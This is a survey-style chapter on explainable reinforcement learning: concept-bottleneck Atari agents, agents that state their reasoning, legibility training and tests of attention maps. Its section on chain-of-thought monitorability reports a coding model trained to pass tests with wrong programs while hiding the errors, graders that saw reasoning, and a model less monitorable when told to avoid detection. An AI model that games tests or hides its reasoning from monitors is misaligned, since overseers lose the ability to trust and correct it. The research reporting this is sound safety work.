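Suppose the player's paddle in Pong is 100 pixels from the top of the screen, and the ball is at 90 and was at 88 in the previous frame. The relations then include a vertical distance of 10 pixels and a downward speed of 2 pixels per frame. A test in the tree can compare the distance with a threshold, and people can read both numbers. The tree is distilled from a small neural network trained on the relations with PPO.

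Delfosse and colleagues trained the agents on nine Atari games for 20 million frames with three seeds. In the "guided" version, a person removed concepts that seemed unnecessary and in some games added rewards. These are the average returns:

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | PPO from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
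| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

The unguided agent beat PPO in seven games and tied in Skiing, so the concept bottleneck doesn't seem to lower the return. Some of the leads are less impressive than they look, because PPO scored far higher in an older version of the games (13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix) than any agent in the table. The newer version is harder because it sometimes repeats the previous action at random. But the baseline may also be weaker because Delfosse and colleagues trained the newer PPO agents without reward clipping (a standard step that limits the size of each reward) to match the training of the SCoBots.

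Guidance helped most in Skiing, where the normal reward for passing between flags arrives only at the end. The added reward encouraged the agent to approach the flags and keep moving. In Kangaroo, players can earn more points by punching monkeys on the lowest floor than by climbing to rescue the young kangaroo, and the unguided and image-based agents never completed the level. With an added reward for approaching the young kangaroo, the agent completed the level. These gains come from expert help as well as the agent's design, although named concepts make such rewards easy to write.

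In Boxing, guidance lowered the return from 97.1 to 69.0. The person who selected the concepts had removed the players' previous positions, so the agent could no longer tell how its opponent was moving. This probably explains at least part of the drop, and it shows how a badly chosen concept list can lower performance by restricting the agent's information.

The relations are also supplied knowledge. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them, the trees did worse in six of the nine games, but neural networks given the same object lists did noticeably worse only in Seaquest. A network can compute a distance from two positions, but a tree that tests one number at a time can only approximate it with many tests.

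### The Pong shortcut

The tree for Pong showed that the unguided agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the enemy's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the enemy paddle towards the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the enemy paddle had a correlation of 99.6%.

Following the enemy and following the ball therefore earn almost the same reward in training, so the agent has no incentive to prefer the ball. Delfosse and colleagues used modified games to tell the two strategies apart. In *NoEnemy*, the enemy plays normally but is invisible. In *LazyEnemy*, it stays still after returning the ball. The unguided SCoBots and the image-based agents both fell to about random play in NoEnemy.

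In this case, removing one concept, the enemy, from the object list and retraining made the agent far more robust. The new agent played well in both normal Pong and NoEnemy, and its return in normal Pong was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before.

However, the readable agent was no more robust than the opaque one until someone intervened. Readability helped people find the shortcut, and the list of named objects made it simple to remove. They also had to recognise that the rule was a mistake, which is easier in Pong than in a task where nobody knows the right strategy.

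### Object knowledge without readable concepts

Unlike ordinary agents, SCoBots decide from readable concepts. In these experiments they also receive a nearly perfect list of objects from the game's memory, which an image-based agent would have to work out for itself. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) separated these two differences by giving ordinary convolutional networks object information as masked images.

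Their *object masks* black out everything except the rectangles around objects. *Binary masks* also paint these rectangles white, *class masks* give each kind of object its own shade, and *planes* put each kind in a separate image. The researchers compared them with ordinary images and with a list of object properties like the one SCoBots use. All the agents learned with PPO. These are their interquartile mean scores in Pong:

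| Input | Original | Lazy enemy | Hidden enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 21.0 | −4.4 | – |
| Object masks | 21.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Binary masks | 21.0 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Class masks | 21.0 | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| Planes | 21.0 | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of object properties | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The agent with the most readable input lost every point against the lazy enemy, while the agent with object masks played almost perfectly. The masks show people which objects the network can use, but not how it uses them. Blüml and colleagues therefore dispute that an agent needs symbolic concepts to avoid the Pong shortcut. They suggest that convolutional filters, which cover small areas, favour the ball because it touches the paddle. A list of coordinates gives no such advantage to nearby objects. This explanation fits the results, but the table doesn't include a direct test of it.

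The masks made agents more robust to new colours in several games, but changes to how objects behave still caused large losses. In Freeway, for example, changing the cars' movement severely lowered scores.

In the shooting game River Raid, the masks made agents less able to handle a changed environment. The masks remove the riverbanks, yet agents with object masks scored 7,939 in the original game, about the same as the 7,849 of agents with ordinary images. When the researchers changed the river's shape, the masked agents dropped to 2,904 and the others only to 6,689. The masked agents could not see the banks, so they had presumably memorized the river's original course. A restriction can therefore have little effect on performance in the training environment but reduce it when the environment changes.

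### Learning the objects from images

A fairer comparison with image-based agents would make SCoBots find the objects themselves. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) did this for Pong and Boxing in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*. Their detector learns to redraw game images as separate objects on a background, and uses motion between frames to locate them more accurately. The agent then groups similar objects into classes, tracks them and computes the relations. PPO trains a neural network on these relations, and another method converts the network into if-then rules.

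Grandien and colleagues tested several network sizes and concept lists. This table uses one configuration per game, the one in which the full system with learned objects and rules did best:

| Input and policy | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| True objects, neural network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| True objects, rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned objects, neural network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Learned objects, rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
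| Ordinary image, neural network | 16.4 | 90.3 |

The table shows the effect of the rules separately from the effect of the supplied objects. In Boxing, replacing the network with rules lowered the return by only 1.8 points when the true objects were supplied, while replacing the true objects with learned ones lowered the network's return by 28 points. Most of the loss therefore came from poor object detection, and converting the network into rules then added to that loss. In Pong, where detection worked better, the rules lowered the return more than the learned objects did.

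Each score comes from only five test episodes, and picking the best configuration makes the full system look better than it usually was. In Pong, the other three configurations with learned objects and rules scored between −7.6 and −3.2. The rules are also hard to read because there are many of them, their conditions are long, and several that recommend different actions can apply at once.

Delfosse and colleagues had simulated detection errors and found less sensitivity to them. They hid 5% of the objects at random and shifted object positions by random amounts with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Neural networks that learned from the resulting object lists did noticeably worse only in Kangaroo. Real detectors, though, make systematic errors, such as repeatedly missing the same object. In a third game, Skiing, Grandien and colleagues' detector mistook many trees for the player, and they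 did not train an agent there.

### How many labels a concept agent needs

Another way to teach an agent its concepts is to have people label examples. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, tried to reduce the number of labels this requires. Their policy has the form

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

where *g* turns an image into named concepts and *f* turns the concepts into an action. Both are neural networks, so people can read the concepts but not the rule that uses them.

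LICORICE alternates between training *g* on labelled images and training *f* with PPO. As the agent improves, it reaches new situations, and some of the labels go to images from these. To avoid labelling nearly identical images, LICORICE skips frames at random. It then trains several copies of the concept network and requests labels for the images on which they disagree most. If three of five copies classify a door as open, one as closed and one as locked, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five agree, it is 0, and a label would probably teach the network little.

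Ye and colleagues compared the returns with those of a PPO agent that received the true concepts. Each result averages five seeds:

| Environment | Labelled images | Concepts per image | Share of maximum return | Share with GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole from images | 500 | 4 | 100% | under 25% |
| DoorKey | 300 | 12 | 99% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 11 | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 8 | 100% | under 25% |
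| Pong | 5,000 | 7 | nearly 100% | under 25% |

An earlier method that labels every image used between 1 and 15 million labels to reach similar returns. Given the same small number of labels as LICORICE, the best of the simpler labelling strategies reached 36% of the maximum return on cart-pole and 89% on DoorKey, a grid world with a key and a locked door.

Even the smaller budgets involve a fair amount of work, because one label covers all the concepts in an image. The 5,000 labels for Pong contain 35,000 values, some of which, such as speeds, a person can't read from a single frame. In the experiment, the labels came from the games' code or memory instead of a person, as a stand-in for a perfect annotator. GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that can interpret images, did reasonably well on the two grid worlds but failed on the tasks that required exact coordinates or physical quantities.

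The nearly perfect returns show that an agent can learn those concepts from few labels without losing return. The comparison doesn't measure whether a concept bottleneck itself lowers return, because the PPO agent used as the maximum also acts on the concepts. Ye and colleagues also didn't test the agents in changed games. An agent that learned the enemy's position as one of its Pong concepts could still depend on the shortcut.

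### Making Atari games easier

Most tests of generalisation make a task different or harder, so a lower score may simply reflect the added difficulty. *HackAtari* (2024) provides controlled changes to Atari games, initially 50 variations of 16 games. The games' source code isn't public, so the software overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. It creates the lazy enemy in Pong by resetting the enemy paddle to its previous height whenever the ball is moving towards the player.

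In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used a larger version of this software to make games easier. They stopped all the cars in Freeway, removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo, and lined up the ice blocks in Frostbite. They tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, with at least 3 seeds and 30 episodes per game.

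Every kind of agent did worse on the variations overall. SCoBots had the smallest drop, at 20%, and lost less than 30% on 9 of 15 selected games, but they still lost heavily on many gameplay changes. The other agents with object information, which used neural networks instead of trees, also resisted colour changes but had larger overall losses. This is some evidence that the relations or the tree added robustness beyond the object information, but it doesn't show which.

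SCoBots can also handle new colours more easily than image-based agents, because they get object positions from the game's memory and recolouring the screen does not change those positions. A detector that works from images would first have to recognise the recoloured objects.

An agent can also lose much of its performance in a modified game and still score well. IMPALA, an image-based agent with a larger network than the other deep agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, yet its average score on the variations stayed above the level of expert human players. Someone who needs the best player in a modified game might therefore prefer IMPALA, but the agent whose performance changes least might be better if predictable behaviour matters more.

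Blüml and colleagues also tested more than 120 people, each on one of the 15 games. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, were tested on it for 15 minutes, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. Scores were higher on the variation in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed and the players may have been tired. These results support the claim that most of the variations are easier. But people could keep learning during the test, while the agents' weights stayed fixed, so part of the human advantage may come from practice on the variation.

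## Experiments with agents trained to state their reasoning

An agent can also give its reasons in words, which people can read without learning to interpret a map or a list of rules. In the corridor, one agent could step left and output "the ticket is on the left" at the same time. Another could first write "fetch the ticket" and pass this sentence to the part of the network that chooses the move. A third could write freely before moving and earn extra points if the text is easy to read. Each of these agents needs a different change to training, either in the reward or in the *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce:

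| Training change | Where it enters | Can the words affect the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting explanations | An extra term in the loss | No, they come from a separate output |
| Writing a thought before acting | An extra term in the loss, and an extra input to the action | Yes |
| Rewarding readable reasoning | An extra term in the reward | Yes, if the agent writes before it answers |

### Predicting explanations

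Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents with a reward for choosing the odd one out among four objects. In one episode, a single object might be green and the rest purple, while the other features come in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons. The agent has to compare all four objects, because if it looked at only three, a triangle might seem unique. They built a 2D version and a harder 3D version, where the agent often has to compare objects from memory.

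During training, the environment supplied two types of explanation. Property explanations described the object in front of the agent, and reward explanations followed a choice and named the features that made it right or wrong. The agent had to predict these sentences with an extra output attached to its memory. In general form, the loss is

$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda \sum_k -\ln p(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}, m)$$

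where *L*_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, *w*ₖ is the *k*-th word of the explanation, *m* is the output of the memory and λ sets the weight of the language task. If the agent gives the three words of an explanation probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the sum is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. To reduce it, training has to make the memory record features such as colour and shape, and the policy reads the same memory.

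Agents trained with explanations solved the task more than 90% of the time in both the 2D and 3D versions. Agents trained without explanations partly learned the 2D task and stayed near chance in 3D. In 2D, they succeeded only when the odd object differed in position or colour, and generally did not learn to use shape or texture. The experiments used five seeds per condition in 2D and three in 3D.

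Several controls show that both the content of the explanations and having to predict them matter. All the 2D agents in the main comparison also learned to reconstruct the image, which provides far more information than a sentence, but this was not enough without explanations. Explanations chosen at random from any room gave no benefit. Explanations that fitted the room but ignored the agent's behaviour helped less than the normal ones. Giving the agent the explanations as input, instead of making it predict them, did not help.

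However, the explanations contained information about which features mattered, which the baseline had to learn from the reward. The gain therefore shows the value of better supervision, not of readable text. Lampinen and colleagues expect that predicting the same features in a non-linguistic form would probably work too.

A second experiment tested generalisation. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agent could rely on any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. Agents whose explanations mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although the reward had never favoured it. The Pong agents that followed the enemy's paddle had faced a similar ambiguity, with two cues that almost always matched. Explanations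 can evidently lead an agent to use the cue that the designer intends, at least in this task and over three seeds.

In the hardest task, the agent had to discover which feature mattered. It played three practice trials with a magic wand that could change one object's colour, shape or texture, then a final trial without the wand, worth ten times as much. Only agents trained with explanations learned to use the practice trials as experiments. The explanations in this task also named the relevant feature, so the agent received direct feedback on what its experiments had shown.

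An agent can learn to predict explanations without its actions depending on them. The agents used no language in the tests, and removing the explanation output from a trained agent would leave every action unchanged. The output could match the right reason while the policy relied on something else, so it isn't an intrinsic explanation. Lampinen and colleagues see this independence as an advantage, because some tasks may be too complex for simple explanations, and forcing an agent to follow them could lower its performance. In terms of the two-part split, their method reduces the learning gap and adds no restriction. They also cite earlier work on classification, which found it better to use descriptions as an extra target than to force all the information through language.

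### Writing a thought before each action

*Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) trains an agent whose actions depend on the thoughts it states. The agent learns from demonstrations, not from reward, and each demonstration pairs every action with a written thought. The results therefore show how well an agent learns from recorded examples, but not how much interaction it would need to learn by trial and error.

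The agent has two modules. The Thought Generator reads the mission, the observations so far and the earlier thoughts, then writes a new thought. The Action Generator reads the mission, the observations and the new thought, then chooses an action. The loss at step *t* is

$$-\alpha \ln \pi_u(th_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, th_{1:t-1}) \;-\; \ln \pi_l(a_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, th_t)$$

where *th* is the thought, *a* the action, *m* the mission and *o* the observations. Hu and Clune set α to 2, which doubles the weight of the thought term.

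Hu and Clune tested the agent in BabyAI, a grid world of nine rooms with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 area in front of it and follows written missions, such as putting one object next to another. A hand-coded program solved the missions, and Hu and Clune translated its internal plan into thoughts such as "open red door to explore". This gave them a million demonstrations without needing human commentary. They hope eventually to use videos of people who talk while they act.

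The baseline was *behavioural cloning*, which imitates the actions and ignores the thoughts. Because it has fewer weights than Thought Cloning, Hu and Clune also trained a control of the same size as Thought Cloning that passes unnamed numbers between its modules instead of words. Thought Cloning learned faster than both and finished with a higher success rate in new environments. They report *p* = 0.008 for both comparisons at the end of training. With five runs of each agent, that is the smallest value a two-sided version of their test can give, so every Thought Cloning run beat every run of both other agents.

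The advantage is clearly real, but the words may not have caused it. The thoughts reveal the solver's plan, which neither comparison agent saw, so the control agent was the same size but had less information. An agent that learned to predict the thoughts without using them as input, like the agents of Lampinen and colleagues, would help show whether it matters that actions depend on the thoughts.

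Hu and Clune also tested the agents on unfamiliar missions. Training missions took 84 steps on average, while the hardest test missions took more than 425. Other test missions combined more tasks than was usual in training. Thought Cloning beat behavioural cloning at every level of difficulty, and its lead grew as the missions became less familiar. It also adapted better after extra training on the harder missions, except at one level where both agents were already nearly perfect. But Hu and Clune compared it only with the smaller baseline in these tests, so part of the lead could come from Thought Cloning's extra weights.

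When Hu and Clune replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's, it succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest missions. The Action Generator could evidently carry out good plans in unfamiliar surroundings, and most failures came from bad thoughts. A person who spots a bad thought can replace it in the same way, though the Action Generator also receives the observations and could in principle ignore the thought.

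The written interface also made training harder, as it did for the robot controller HiRoC. At first, the Action Generator trained only with the solver's perfect thoughts. In tests it had to use the agent's own thoughts, and the agent often alternated between wrong plans. Switching suddenly to the agent's own thoughts during training led to nonsense. Hu and Clune found the cause by reading what the agent wrote, and solved the problem by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's.

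### Rewarding a consistent language

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the reward usually arrives after the final answer. The text before the answer is the *chain of thought*. The model reads its own text as it continues, so the chain of thought can affect the answer.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and for marking where the reasoning begins and ends. Its success rate on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language:

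$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

This can lower accuracy because of how the training method compares answers. It samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the model writes four answers:

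| Answer | Advantage, accuracy only | Advantage with language reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all in English | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| Correct, half in English | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Wrong, all in English | −1.00 | −0.45 |
| Wrong, half in English | −1.00 | −1.34 |

With the language reward, training encourages the correct mixed-language answer and discourages the wrong English answer less than half as strongly as it would without the reward. If all four answers were correct, their rewards would differ only because of language.

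DeepSeek measured the effect of rewarding consistent language on a smaller model with 7 billion weights. The model's mathematics scores stayed about the same and its coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer the more readable text. The experiment shows that using a consistent language lowers performance only slightly, but the same isn't necessarily true of readable reasoning, because English words that make no sense would earn just as high a reward.

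*Think Natively* (2025) reports a similar loss of accuracy in a small model trained with a reward for reasoning in the language of the question. Without that reward, the model was more accurate but answered every question in English, which not all of its users could read.

### Rewarding solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) rewarded something closer to readability. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and measured *legibility* by how well people could tell right solutions from wrong ones in 45 seconds.

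Researchers first used reinforcement learning to train a model only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible, even though the reward did not penalise clear text. People judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly than those it had written before this training.

To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues added a much smaller model, the *verifier*, and trained it to predict whether a solution was correct. The main model, the *prover*, earned rewards for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. In its helpful role, the solutions had to be correct, and in its sneaky role, they had to be wrong. The next verifier was trained on the wrong solutions, which made it better at rejecting them.

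After several rounds, the helpful solutions were as easy for people to check as those from before training, and more of them were correct. But the model still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60% for the first model and 80% for the second.

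The reward formula probably accounts for some of the loss in accuracy. In the helpful role, a correct solution with a verifier score 0.5 above average earned 0.5, and a wrong one with the same score earned −0.5. Any solution with a below-average score earned −1, even if it was correct. A correct but unconvincing solution could therefore earn less than a convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this formula because a version that put correctness first trained less well. Solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover, and neither accurate nor readable when it was 10,000 times smaller.

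Kim and Lee avoided the conflict by dividing the work. They trained one model, the solver, only for correct answers. A second model, the translator, then rewrote each solution in a form that a verifier could check, and earned rewards for keeping the solver's answer. These are the accuracies on 1,024 test problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
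| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

With the translator, the system got about one fewer answer right in the whole test. However, the solver reached its answer before the translator began, so the rewritten solution is closer to a post hoc explanation. It can help people check the answer, but it may not show how the solver got there. Kim and Lee ran no test with people, so they don't know how much easier the solutions became to check. Their ordinary prover-verifier model fell much further behind than OpenAI's had. They suggest that such a model may do badly partly because it has no room to reason before it writes its proof.

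Training only for correct answers doesn't always make text unintelligible. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) used an AI judge to rate legibility and found a drop of only 2.1 points after such training. Its own method, which trains the reasoning with help from several other models, kept an average score of 94.1. However, an AI judge's rating is a very different measure from how well a person can follow the text under time pressure. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a text can be coherent at every step and still skip a step that only a strong model can fill in. An AI judge might overlook a gap that would leave the person stuck.

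### The cost in length

Some recent studies measure *monitorability*, which is how well a person or another program can tell from a model's chain of thought what the model is doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures part of it with two scores. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. An AI judge rates both from 0 to 4.

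Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used these scores to measure the trade-offs of readable reasoning. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason in fewer tokens. Short reasoning takes less compute, but it can leave out steps that a reader needs. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the combined score for legibility and coverage fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

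They then trained the shortened model with a reward for reasoning that makes a difference to the output. For the *i*-th of *n* attempts at the same prompt *x*, with chain of thought *z*ᵢ and output *o*ᵢ, the reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

where |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the output. Suppose the output is one token long and there are two attempts. If the output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. If it has the same probability after both, the reward is zero. Igl and colleagues had penalised the information that a summary carries about the state, whereas this reward increases the information that the reasoning carries about the output. A further penalty discourages changes in which outputs follow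 from a given text, so that the words keep their meaning.

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On GPQA, the model lost about a fifth of its token savings but regained more than half of the lost monitorability. Readable reasoning therefore took more computation in this experiment, but Anwar and colleagues report that accuracy stayed the same or improved on MMLU-Pro and AIME. The original loss of monitorability was only 0.31 points on a 4-point scale, and an AI judge gave all the scores. The experiment doesn't show how restoring reasoning that had become unintelligible would affect token use or accuracy.

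They also applied the method to a coding model that they had trained to pass the visible tests with incorrect programs and to give reasoning that concealed the errors. The share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, and a monitor that read the reasoning detected 37.4% of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4%. Both readability and performance improved, but the model's behaviour had been unusually bad to begin with.

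### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

The companies that train the largest models treat the reasoning in different ways. When DeepSeek trained R1, it directly rewarded the language of the reasoning. It left the reasoning out of the reward for helpfulness but included it in the reward for harmlessness. OpenAI thinks it is a mistake to let automated graders see the chain of thought, because training could then favour reasoning that scores well over reasoning that reveals what the model is doing.

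Companies have nevertheless made this mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment, covers a case at OpenAI in which a grader that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of the training attempts in the affected stage for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem with a new system that scans training runs for such errors. Anthropic had a similar lapse that affected 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

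OpenAI's monitorability score stayed roughly constant through the affected training. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training without the error and got the same score. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, considers this moderately strong evidence that the damage was small. It adds that the score might not reveal a rare change, such as a model that stops mentioning a harmful goal it used to mention in one attempt in a thousand.

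Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to protect it. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a reward for the answer can change the reasoning too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among several possible causes of lost monitorability, but it studies rewards that fail to capture what the designer wanted.

Monitorability can fall in newer models even when a company tries to preserve it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model has more control over what it writes there. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks safety and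 security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI still describes monitorable reasoning as a core goal of its research.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes stronger wording from the model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" and lower monitorability than Sol at most output lengths. Part of the concern is Astra's design, which Fortune (2026) reports is a *looped Transformer*. This design runs the model's internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation without writing it down. According to Fortune, several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

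Outside researchers can now make some of these comparisons, because OpenAI has released part of its test suite and added results for older models to their system cards. But Astra and Sol differ in much more than how readable their reasoning is, so the drop doesn't show that less readable reasoning made Astra more capable. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without a measure that protects the reasoning and compare the two versions' performance, as DeepSeek did on a small scale with its language reward.

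## Do the explanations show what drives the agent?

When an explainable agent plays as well as its baseline, we can conclude that explainability didn't hurt performance only if the readable part contributes to the agent's decisions. If the agent's later layers ignore the map or sentence it displays, it is an ordinary agent with a display attached and should play as well as one. In trees and short programs, the readable part is the whole policy, so it always determines the decision. For attention maps and written reasons, only experiments can show whether the readable part contributes.

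### A bright spot on the wrong object

In an invented example, a picture shows a row of four squares, with a lamp on square 2 and a ball on square 3. The lamp and the ball have a brightness of 1, and the empty squares have a brightness of 0. A convolutional layer turns the picture into four cells, and its filter gives each cell the brightness of the square to its right, so the cells have the values 1, 1, 0 and 0. The agent's attention weights are always 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 and 0.05, and it jumps if the weighted sum of the cell values is above 0.5.

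| Picture | Weighted sum | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp and ball | 0.90 | Jump |
| Lamp removed | 0.85 | Jump |
| Ball removed | 0.05 | Stay |

An attention map drawn over this picture puts 85% of the weight on the lamp, yet removing the lamp changes nothing. The second cell, which lies over the lamp, contains information about the ball next to it. The map correctly shows which cell the agent used, but it misleads readers who assume that the cell describes only the square beneath it. Filters in a working agent mix each square with its neighbours, so the mistake is usually less extreme. But each cell in Mott and colleagues' Atari agent still covers enough of the screen to include several objects.

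### Two kinds of test

An experimenter can test an explanation by changing either the readable part itself or the thing it seems to point to, then measuring the agent's action. The two tests may give different results. Setting the weight on the second cell to zero lowers the sum to 0.05 and the agent stays, so its action does depend on what the map shows. But removing the lamp shows that the lamp is not why the agent jumps, as a person might conclude from the map.

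In these tests, an edit can produce an input unlike anything in training, and the agent may then act differently only because the input is unfamiliar. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem for a model that makes navigation decisions on roads. The researchers keep the images and instructions the same but replace the model's reasoning with a fixed text that ends in "turn right", taken from the model's own earlier outputs. An edit that has no effect can also mislead, because the agent may have the same information from another source.

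The other way is to ask people to predict the agent's next action, identify its goal or find a fault. This tests whether they can use the explanation, which editing the agent can't do, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. In normal Pong, someone who believed that the agent follows the ball would have predicted its moves very well, even though the agent was following the enemy's paddle.

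### Turning claims about maps into experiments

Researchers have rarely tested the conclusions they draw from maps of important image areas. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on such maps. Forty of these claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, not just describe where it looks. Only three came with further experimental evidence, and none of the nine claims based on attention maps did.

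Atrey and colleagues propose a fixed form for such claims, in which researchers state which object is bright on the map, what they infer the agent has learned to recognise, and what behaviour this leads to. In Breakout, for example, players can score quickly by opening a tunnel through the wall of bricks and sending the ball behind it. Maps are often bright around the tunnel, and the usual claim is that the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and moves its paddle to send the ball there.

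They tested three claims of this kind on ordinary convolutional agents, using rebuilt versions of two Atari games in which an experimenter can move objects or change the score. Changing the game this way is a fairer test than blurring pixels, because a blur creates a picture that the game could never show. In each test, they drew three types of post hoc map.

To test the tunnel claim, Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the tunnel should have stayed about equally bright on the map wherever it was. Instead it became brighter when the bricks moved right and dimmer when they moved left, and moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern. However, this test measured the map, not where the agent sent the ball. The agent may have learned to aim at tunnels in only one part of the screen, in which case the map was faithful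 and the general claim was wrong.

The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, where the maps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's character. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward in all four cases, by varying amounts, often because it died early. Yet the maps hardly changed, and the correlations between the change in the map and the change in reward were only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the displayed score affects the agent, but not how.

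The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become brighter on the maps as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, two of the five enemies showed a clear but weak relation between distance and brightness, in opposite directions. When the researchers moved the enemies, all the correlations were within 0.07 of zero. The researchers had based the claim on a pattern they thought they saw in the maps, but it wasn't there. They conclude that maps can be used to form hypotheses about an agent but not to confirm them.

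### What this means for built-in attention

All three tests used post hoc maps, so they don't directly measure how faithful built-in attention is. The objection to unnatural pictures doesn't apply to built-in attention, because the agent computes its attention weights from the real screen. In a softmax bottleneck, those weights also determine how much each cell contributes. Mott and colleagues' agent kept most of its score without the low weights.

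The objections to how people interpret maps apply fully here. Mott and colleagues' claim that the agent uses "trip wires" in Space Invaders is the kind that Atrey and colleagues describe. Testing it would require placing bullets on and off the bright spots beside the ship and comparing how the ship moves.

The Amidar result also applies here, because the agent's action depends on how later layers process the information that attention passes on. In the lamp example, the map is identical in all three pictures, but the agent stays in one and jumps in the other two.

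Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeatedly changing the game would work poorly with agents that have a memory, since earlier changes can affect later actions. This would be a practical obstacle with Mott and colleagues' agent, which has two memories.

### Attention trajectories

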